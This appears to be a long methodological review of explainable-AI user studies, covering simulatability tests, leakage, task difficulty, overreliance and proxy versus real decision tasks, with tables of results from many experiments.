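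Some researchers measure several abilities in one study. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants forecast bike demand with a model's help and answered multiple-choice questions about how the model behaves. The researchers separately measured whether participants recognised where the model performs poorly.

### Five explanation methods in two simulation tests

Hase and Bansal tried to isolate the effect of explanations on people's ability to predict a model's outputs. They used two models. One classified film review excerpts as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. The other predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 and was right 83% of the time.

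They tested five explanation methods. LIME approximates the model's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum and displays the weights. Anchors are the if-then rules that Alufaisan and colleagues later used. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that changes the model's prediction. The prototype method shows a similar typical case, and the composite method combines the other four.

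The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true answer and the model's prediction.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the new inputs again, without seeing explanations of them.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true answer, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, then repeated the same items with an explanation of the original prediction.

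Someone who knows nothing about the model but can always tell whether a review is positive would correctly predict an 81% accurate model's output 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose forward-test inputs on which the model was right half the time, so that this strategy would score only 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction, so repeating the original output also scored 50%. Participants had to answer every item, because an explanation that covers only a few cases could have looked good if people had skipped the rest.

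Hase and Bansal randomly assigned each of 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, to one method and one dataset. Ten of them took a second test with a new combination. After exclusions, there were 2,166 predictions from 39 tests, or about four tests for each of the ten combinations. The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns pool both tests and the last two pool both datasets, so each prediction counts in two columns.

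| Method | Reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

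Of the 20 changes, only those for LIME on census data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) are significant. Both results are tentative, because 20 comparisons would produce one significant result on average even if all five methods were useless. The other methods may also help, since margins of error of around ten points don't rule out large gains.

In the counterfactual test, an explanation can fail when the edit removes the word it depends on. For example, the model had classified the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was a rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" are classified this way. The edited version replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and participants could not use it to work out the new prediction.

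Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations had some of the highest ratings (4.5 for reviews and 5.1 for census data) but no significant effect on accuracy. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal checked whether people were right more often after giving a higher rating. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for census data was almost the same. The study therefore found no clear evidence that ratings predict helpfulness, though a modest link remains possible.

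### Did people improve through practice?

Colin and colleagues criticized this design in 2021 because participants always did the no-explanation round first and saw the true answers during training.

The first criticism is serious. Participants saw the same items again in the second round, so practice could have improved their scores, yet Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement only to the explanations. In the forward test, the five changes average 0.2 points, which suggests little practice effect, unless tiredness or confusing explanations cancelled it out. In the counterfactual test, all five changes are positive and average 6 points. Practice could produce that pattern, which casts doubt on the significant result for prototypes. Comparisons between methods are safer, because everyone had the same practice.

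Adding a group that does both rounds without explanations would make it possible to measure the practice effect. If that group improved by 6 points, subtracting its improvement would reduce the prototypes' gain from 9.5 points to 3.5. Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by putting different people in each arm.

The true answers are less of a problem. Participants saw them in both rounds, so the answers alone can't explain an improvement, and because the test items were balanced, guessing the truth didn't help. Showing the true answers could still distract people from what the model does, and forward simulation doesn't require them. But in a study of failure prediction, people may need to see some true answers to learn where the model goes wrong.

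### When the explanation gives away the answer

In the original form of forward simulation, participants see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. Suppose a loan model's "explanation" is a coloured border around the application, green for approval and red for refusal. Participants could predict the output from the border without understanding the model. This problem, in which an explanation shown during the test reveals the output, is called leakage.

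Ordinary explanations also reveal the model's output. Hase and Bansal's LIME display included the model's estimated output, so they did not show explanations of the test items in the forward test. A sentence such as "Maria owes too much" reveals a refusal without stating it.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured leakage by training a language model to predict outputs and testing it with the explanation alone. The model succeeded for about 85% of human-written explanations in a set of common-sense questions, and for about 97% in a set of questions about how two sentences relate. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since there were only a few possible answers. Leakage makes a high score hard to interpret, but Hase and colleagues stress that it doesn't make an explanation bad, because good reasons often point to the conclusion.

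Researchers have several remedies, and all of them would stop the coloured border from winning.

| Remedy | What happens to the coloured border | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide explanations during the test | Participants have to predict new cases without it | The test measures only general lessons that people remember |
| Use counterfactual simulation | It repeats an output that participants already know | Results depend on how researchers edit the inputs |
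| Show where to look, but not which output follows | It is not allowed | Few real explanations can meet this condition |
| Adjust the score for leakage | It gets no score, because every case leaks | Researchers need extra measurements, and a few cases can dominate the score |

Hiding explanations is the simplest remedy and suits explanations meant to teach people how a model generally behaves. It is less suitable for a tool that always displays an explanation, because its users never have to remember one. Memory can also limit the results. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned, and they could not look back at the examples.

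For the adjusted score, Hase and colleagues separate the cases in which the explanation alone reveals the output (leaking cases) from the rest. They calculate the improvement over seeing only the input for each group, then average the two improvements. For example, if explanations raise accuracy by 35 points in 80 leaking cases and lower it by 5 points in 20 others, the ordinary average gain is 27 points, but the adjusted gain is (35 − 5) / 2 = 15. Weighting the groups equally prevents a large gain in the bigger group from obscuring a loss in the smaller one. But when 97% of cases leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score, so a few cases can change the result.

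### Predicting correctly and giving the right reason

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, kept the explanations visible but designed them so that they could not leak the AI's answer. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map marked the stretch but did not reveal the class, so participants still had to look at the curve.

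The researchers shifted the heat maps so that different groups saw 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap with the correct stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new curves.

| Overlap | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

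Guessing would score 50%, and many people stayed close to that even with perfect heat maps. Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern. They may have recognised the pattern without being able to put it into words, or they may have been lucky, since about 6% of people who guess on 20 curves get at least 14 right. A study that measures only prediction or only description can therefore misjudge what people understand.

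People may also fail a task because the explanation lacks the information they need. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested this with 316 people and a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. Some participants saw SHAP scores, and others saw curves showing how the predicted score changes when one input changes. They then answered questions covering several of the proxy tasks, such as which inputs had the largest effect and what an applicant could change to reach a score of 50. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation".

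SHAP scores don't show what would happen if an input changed. People who had only these scores correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that the scores could answer, but chose "cannot tell" for only 28.7% of the questions that the scores couldn't answer. Practice with a chatbot that pointed out these limits and supplied the missing information raised the second figure to 65.7%, although participants couldn't use the chatbot during the test. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, to 80.4%, so participants had not learned to choose "cannot tell" every time.

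When participants must choose an answer, as in Hase and Bansal's test, a lucky guess counts as understanding. Adding a "cannot tell" option lets researchers detect people who read too much into an explanation, but scoring that option requires researchers to decide what the explanation supports.

### Explanations written by language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used counterfactual simulation to test explanations by GPT-4, an older language model. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

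Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 700 predictions per round, the 2-point gain is less than one standard error if the answers are independent. Practice could also have contributed, because the order of the rounds was fixed, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The study therefore offers little evidence that the explanations helped people predict GPT-4, and some reason to worry that they made people overconfident.

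Accuracy depended heavily on the type of edit. When the new question included supporting facts, accuracy was 76% without explanations and 82% with them. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy was 36% and 40%, worse than guessing in both rounds. A researcher who used only one type of edit could have reached a very different conclusion about how predictable GPT-4 is.

Counterfactual simulation can also work with longer outputs. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped with predicting news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. They suggest that the method suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

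Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, adapted the task of naming features to language models' reasoning traces. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time and checked whether the model then wrote a different later sentence. Eighty participants had to pick, from four sentences, the one whose deletion had changed the later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%.

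This is strong evidence that readers can't tell which sentence caused the next one, but they may still follow the overall solution. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting it changed how the model continued, but a reader who wants to know how the model solved the sum could reasonably ignore it.

### Language models as test participants

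Many recent simulation studies also use language models to make the predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models' explanations of their own answers raised other models' accuracy at predicting them by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This shows that the explanations contain useful information, but people may not be able to use it. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the average accuracy of two language models by about 15 and 31 points, compared with 2 points for people. On the items that people also judged, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

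Leakage is a problem here too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a separate model to predict outputs from each type of explanation, and gives that model explanations for the test items as well. A type of explanation that encodes the output, as the coloured border does, could therefore score highly.

Hiding explanations during the test may not be enough either. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a classifier's outputs with explanations, then had them predict new outputs without explanations. A language model that saw only the task description and the class names matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets, and explanations then added little. The researchers had chosen cases on which the classifier was right half the time, so always giving the true answer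 would have matched it only 50% of the time. The language model must therefore have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same cases were hard for both.

Replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the class the classifier had predicted. It beat every genuine concept-based explanation, because the language model could learn from it what the labels meant and then solve the task itself. In the loan example, participants who learn that "Class_1" means refusal can use common sense about who should get a loan. Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline whenever class names are hidden, and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, where knowing the right answer doesn't help predict the output.

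## How difficult the task should be

A proxy task can hide the benefit of an explanation if it is too easy or too hard. Rong and colleagues recommend a task of carefully balanced difficulty, but a task can be difficult in at least three ways. For a loan officer whose model has just refused an applicant, they are:

- question difficulty, or how hard it is for an unaided person to find the right answer (would this applicant repay?)
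- model difficulty, or how hard it is to predict what the model will output
- checking cost, or how much work it takes to find out, with the explanation's help, whether the output is right.

The difficulty of the task itself, of predicting the model's output, and of checking the explanation can vary independently. Nobody can be sure who will repay a loan, but anyone who knows the formula of a simple loan model can predict its output. If the explanation for a refusal is an unpaid debt, a loan officer can check the credit file within a minute. If the explanation is a list of 40 SHAP scores, the officer could spend an hour going through it and still not know whether the refusal was a mistake.

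### Floor and ceiling effects in an invented example

A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone scores at chance, and a ceiling effect when nearly everyone scores perfectly. Either one leaves little room for scores to differ between groups.

In an invented example, 100 people answer yes-or-no questions about what a loan model will do. On their own, 25 work out one relevant fact about the model, 25 work out two, 25 three and 25 four. The explanation always gives each person one more fact. People who have enough facts for a case answer correctly, and the rest guess.

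| Cases | Facts needed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Middling | 3 | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| Hard | 6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The explanation gives people the same amount of information in every case, but it would appear useless in a study on the easy and hard cases. If a study used equal numbers of all three kinds, the average gain would be 4.2 points, and the researchers would need roughly nine times as many answers to detect it as with cases of medium difficulty alone.

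Floor and ceiling effects both occurred in one experiment in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), in which 86 people predicted the moves of AI players in board games similar to noughts and crosses. Ten people got the first prediction right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. The study found no significant differences between its arms. Grading the answers instead of marking them right or wrong did not solve the problem, because scores on the second and third predictions then moved from the floor to the ceiling.

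People can also reach a ceiling well below 100% accuracy. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people learned to sort breast cancer cells into four categories. After a little practice they did almost as well as the neural network, so they had almost nothing left to learn from its explanations.

### When the model is hard to predict

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, deliberately chose a hard task. Their classifiers sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, which people do with only about 60% accuracy. People who can't recognise a fake review have few preconceptions about the answer that could affect their predictions of the classifier's output.

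The 173 participants guessed the classifier's output for each review. They then edited the review to make the classifier less confident, without changing what it said about the stay. In the 20 training rounds, most groups saw an explanation while they edited. In the 10 test rounds, nobody did. These are the results for BERT, a neural network for text, with about 25 people per group:

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose classification people reversed |
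|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients (another feature attribution) | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model that imitates BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of 40 telltale words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

Participants' guesses about the model's output were only slightly better than chance in every group, and no explanation improved them significantly. The editing task did show differences between the methods. People who had seen the list of telltale words reversed a larger share of classifications than the control group, by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 27). A study that measured only guesses would have missed this benefit. Arora and colleagues suggest that people need to know how all the words combine to predict an output, but only a few associations to manipulate it.

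However, the list suits the editing task particularly well, because people could remember its words and put them into a review. About 18% of insertions in the test rounds contained a word from the list. The result is therefore more relevant to how people could fool a classifier than to how they anticipate its outputs. Floor effects have remained a problem in later studies, such as the 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues.

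Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, controlled the difficulty of the task through their choice of images. Their 64 participants studied 12 images with the network's results, then predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 similar images. The network gives each image a score and reports an animal if the score exceeds a threshold. In pilot studies, people found the network's results almost unpredictable for images with scores near the threshold and easy to predict for images with high scores, so the researchers used images with scores in between.

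People who saw saliency maps on the example images predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). The images were of medium difficulty, and the study might well have missed this modest gain with very easy or very hard ones.

The scores also depended on how often the network was wrong. The study used six images that the network classified correctly, four in which it saw an animal that was not there and four in which it missed one. Participants predicted 79.4% of the correct outputs, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses, largely because they expected the network to be right. If the network had been right on 90% of the images, the same success rates would have produced an overall score of about 76% instead of 58%, even though participants would have understood the network no better.

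*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied how difficult a model was to understand while keeping the question the same. In the study, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from different versions of a model, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment and either showed or hid how it weighted them. A fifth group had no model. All four versions gave practically the same predictions.

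People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output (p < 0.001). Those who saw the weights of the eight-input model were worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Showing people how a model works can therefore make its output harder to predict if there is too much to take in.

Making the model easier to predict did not help people use its predictions better. On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one (p = 0.5). One unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who did not (p = 0.003). In a later experiment, this difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the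 odd room counts on the screen.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the ease of accepting its answer. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people won't read it. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is laborious and checking is quick.

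The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The first study had 340 participants and used mazes with sides of 10, 25 or 50 squares. The table shows how much the highlighted path reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's answer, in the units of the researchers' statistical model.

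| Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Only the result for the largest mazes is clearly above zero. The pattern fits the theory, but the intervals overlap a lot, so the evidence that explanations help more on harder mazes is weaker than the evidence that they help on the largest ones. The result for small mazes may also be a floor effect. The researchers used only those small mazes that everyone in a pilot had solved unaided, so few people would have accepted a wrong exit even without an explanation.

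Further experiments kept the mazes the same size but varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. Another 170 people received the path as written directions ("left, left, up"), which they had to trace through the maze. They overrelied more than people who saw the path highlighted, and no less than people who received no explanation. The researchers recruited this group later instead of randomly assigning people to the two formats. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so a flat fee may make an explanation look less useful than it would be to someone with more at stake.

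These results may not extend to most explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that a path through a maze lets people verify the answer, whereas highlighted words in a review show what influenced the model but not whether its conclusion is right. A longer review would take more work to read, but the highlights still wouldn't show whether the answer is right.

### Matching the AI's accuracy to people's

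Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier evidence for explanations. They list eight studies, including the one with anaesthesiologists, in which people did better with an AI's explained advice than alone. In all eight, the AI alone was more accurate than the people, even when they had its advice.

When the AI is much more accurate than the participants, an explanation can improve their decisions merely by persuading them to follow it more often. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone and the AI is right 90% of the time. If they follow the AI in a random half of cases and decide the rest alone, they score 75%. An uninformative explanation that persuades them to follow the AI in 70% of cases raises this to 81%. If the AI were also right only 60% of the time, the same explanation would not change their score.

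Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to that of unaided people. In pilot studies, people working alone correctly judged whether reviews were positive or negative 87% of the time for beer and 85% for books, and they correctly answered 67% of questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers then chose items on which the AI scored 84%, 84% and 65%, respectively. They also paid participants a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

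Each arm had about 100 people. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and 88% when highlighted words also explained the answer. Explanations made no significant difference on book reviews or LSAT questions either. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is what we would expect if the explanations mainly persuaded them to agree with the AI. On book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong.

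Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that people and AI can help each other, since they may make the same mistakes. Participants gained less from the AI on book reviews, where it was rarely right when most of them were wrong. They also saw the AI's confidence in every arm of the comparison, so it can't show whether explanations would help people who see only the AI's answer.

### When the AI outperforms the participants

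On many tasks, people and AI now perform equally well only if researchers choose unusual items or use a weak model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with more than 420 people on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The main analysis excludes one set of factual questions because the AI answered 98.3% of them correctly. On the rest, the AI scored 68.9%, and the majority vote of three to five people scored 49.9%.

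The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would therefore have given an accuracy of only about 78%, and the researchers' best method of choosing between the two answers reached 69.3%. A more capable AI would probably leave people even less to contribute.

The researchers also selected 191 questions on which the AI was least confident. On the portion used for testing, people scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% when they saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The AI alone scored 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and an insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. Selecting hard questions lowered both the AI's accuracy and people's. No group saw the two answers without explanations, so the gain may have come from the answers alone.

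*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) chose items so that the AI was right on exactly 60%. In one experiment, 100 people completed patterns of abstract shapes. They scored 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four arms that saw an AI's answer. Explanations, heat maps and probabilities made no significant difference. The AI's accuracy was artificially low but still more than twice that of participants without AI, so those who saw its answers could have scored 60% by copying them. Participants may also have found the puzzles too hard to check. When given explanations written by a language model, they corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes.

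Explanations did much better in the second experiment, which used LSAT questions and answers by ChatGPT-5. Each arm had 20 people.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
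| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, so persuasion alone can't account for the gain. The gain was 24 points over showing the answer alone, which is far too large to plausibly be due to chance. The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where they had not helped either. However, if ChatGPT-5 normally gets far more than 60% of such questions right, the mistakes that participants saw came from a small and perhaps unusual set. The study also had no unaided group, so it is unclear how closely the AI's accuracy matched the participants' unaided accuracy.

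A matched study can still show whether an explanation helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones, but not how much it would improve decisions with a much more accurate AI. Suppose an explanation raises the share of wrong outputs that people correct from 30% to 50%, and lowers the share of right outputs that they accept from 98% to 97%. If the AI is right 60% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 7.4 points. If it is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises by only 0.05 points. Researchers should state how often the AI is right in ordinary use.

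Researchers should compare the performance of people using the AI with that of the AI working alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, and 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were stronger.

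### A procedure for choosing items

The experiments suggest five steps:

1. Pilot the items on people who see no explanations. If the main study will show everyone the AI's output, the pilot should show it too.
2. Discard items on which people score at chance or nearly perfectly, using limits set in advance.
3. Match difficulty across the arms, preferably by giving every arm the same items with the same AI outputs.
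4. Fix the share of AI errors, so that every participant sees the same number of wrong outputs.
5. Report the results by difficulty, and separately for right and wrong AI outputs.

The pilot matters because researchers are poor judges of difficulty. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants estimated how many attempts an AI would need to draw various diagrams. They judged one diagram to be harder than another that had more parts, possibly because the smaller one contained a loop.

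A pilot can also be too small. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their mazes on six people and discarded any medium or hard maze that all six solved. The average solve rate in their pilots was 83.5%, and a maze with that rate has a one in three chance of being solved by all six people. With 30 people per maze, it would almost never be solved by everyone.

The rule about chance needs care on items where the AI is wrong, because people who trust the AI will score below chance on them, as Alqaraawi's participants did on the network's misses. These items are not at the floor, since a good explanation could raise the score a lot. Researchers who discarded every low-scoring item would remove the mistakes that explanations should help people catch.

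AI errors can be easier to spot in one arm than in another, even when both arms have the same share of them. In Cohen and colleagues' pattern experiment, participants in different arms saw answers from different AI models, so one arm's four mistakes may have been more obvious than another's. In the maze experiments, the wrong answers were spread evenly over short, medium and long paths, so participants could not use path length to predict when the AI would be wrong.

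After the study, researchers should check whether the items were as difficult as planned. *Evaluating Bayesian Model Visualisations* (2022) tests whether people's responses differ from both random and perfect ones, and reports that three of its tasks were probably too easy. Few studies report results by difficulty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, finds that they often ignore task difficulty altogether.

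The main objection to this procedure is that selecting items makes the task less like real work. A loan officer's caseload, for example, may consist mostly of easy decisions. If 80% of the cases in the invented example were easy, 15% middling and 5% hard, the explanation would improve overall accuracy by only 1.9 points, whereas a study of only middling cases would show an improvement of 12.5 points. If researchers publish results by difficulty, readers can calculate the improvement for their own caseload.

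The calculation assumes that the mix of cases doesn't change how people treat each kind, which may be false. Someone who sees the AI fail on four cases out of ten will probably check it more carefully than someone who sees one failure a week. Selected items are therefore best for finding out whether an explanation can help at all. To decide whether to install it, a bank also needs a trial on an unselected sample of its own cases, where the AI errs at its usual rate, though this takes far more participants.

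## Predicting the AI versus making the decision

Participants who have to predict an AI's output have little choice but to study the explanation, because the task is about the AI. A loan officer, who has to judge the applicant, can read the explanation, skim it, copy the AI's recommendation or ignore both, and may do whatever is quickest on a busy day.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that proxy tasks, such as predicting the AI's output, can be misleading tests of how well explanations help people make decisions. Using an explanation takes mental effort, which people tend to avoid, even in medical diagnosis. They have to make that effort to predict the AI's output, but they can avoid it when making a real decision. An explanation that helps people who study it may therefore do little for people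 who are free to skip it, and the explanation that performs best in a proxy task may not be the best one in actual use.

### The same 24 plates in two experiments

Buçinca and colleagues tested the argument with photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. It judged 18 plates correctly and six incorrectly.

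In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer for each plate from the photograph, the true fat content and an explanation. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

There were two types of explanation, example-based and rule-based, which the researchers call inductive and deductive. An example-based explanation showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar, and people had to work out what this implied about the plate in question. A rule-based explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, but people had to supply the rule, such as that bacon is fatty. Everyone who saw explanations had one type for 12 plates and the other type for the remaining 12.

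Both types of explanation could expose the AI's mistakes. For one plate of apples and beets, the AI listed avocados and bacon. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the similar examples showed that the AI had mistaken the food for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: rules | Deciding: examples | Deciding: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
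| Preferred the AI with this type | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred it more with examples, while people who made decisions trusted and preferred it more with rules. When the AI was wrong, people predicted its answer about equally well with either type of explanation, but people making decisions gave the right answer more often with examples than with rules (p = 0.01).

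Ratings from the decision task were therefore a worse guide to performance than those from the proxy task. A designer who followed decision-makers' preferences would have chosen rules, which left more of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Participants in the proxy task preferred examples, although their accuracy gave no reason to choose either type.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. In the proxy task, people rated rules as slightly more mentally demanding than examples (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). They had to use the explanations, so they preferred the easier type. People making decisions could skip the harder explanations and accept the recommendation. They may also have thought that an AI with more demanding explanations must be more competent. This is plausible, but the researchers don't report how long people looked at the explanations or any ratings of mental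 demand from the decision task.

### How strong the evidence is

The reversal in preferences is probably not due to chance. The share of people who preferred examples was 25 percentage points higher in the proxy task than in the decision task, a gap of more than three standard errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and report that the main results matched in statistical significance, though they give no figures.

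The cause of the reversal is less certain, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two tasks, and the tasks differed in more than the attention they required. People saw the true fat content only in the proxy task and the AI's recommendation only in the decision task. A list of ingredients is more useful to someone who has to estimate how much fat is on a plate than to someone who already knows. People may have preferred rules in the decision task because they learned more about the food from them.

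The difference in performance is weaker evidence against proxy tasks. The type of explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either experiment. In the decision task, examples helped more with the six plates that the AI got wrong, but rules did slightly better on the 18 that it got right (81% against 78%). Overall accuracy was therefore about 74% with examples and 73% with rules. The advantage of examples on the AI's mistakes is also based on only three wrong recommendations per person for each type of explanation.

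The proxy task was flawed because participants could do well without reading the explanations. They knew the true fat content, and the AI was correct on three quarters of the plates, so anyone who always gave the true answer would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 64%. Hase and Bansal had designed their test to prevent this shortcut. People who used it would have scored the same with either type of explanation, which may have hidden a difference between the types. The tie might therefore not occur in a better forward simulation test.

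The decision experiment also tested whether explanations helped. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with only the AI's recommendation, and 74% with both a recommendation and an explanation. The recommendation added 22 points and the explanation another 6. People without AI did no better than guessing (50%), and people with explanations did about as well as they would have by copying the AI every time.

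The 6-point gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test appears to treat each answer as independent. Its 2,014 error degrees of freedom equal the number of answers from the two AI arms (84 people with 24 answers each) minus two. An intraclass correlation of just 0.02 among each person's answers would raise the p-value above 0.05. The comparison arm also had only 19 people. The 22-point gain is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this correlation. The comparisons between examples and rules don't have this problem, because those tests used one pair of averages per person.

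Both experiments used a single subject, nutrition, and a simulated AI. The decision task was also simplified, since people received a fixed payment to judge photographs of food they were not going to eat. Someone planning meals for a diabetic relative might read the explanations much more carefully.

### When people think aloud

Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the AI with examples, nine said they trusted examples more, and ten found examples easier to understand. Their preferences resembled those from the proxy task, even though they were making decisions.

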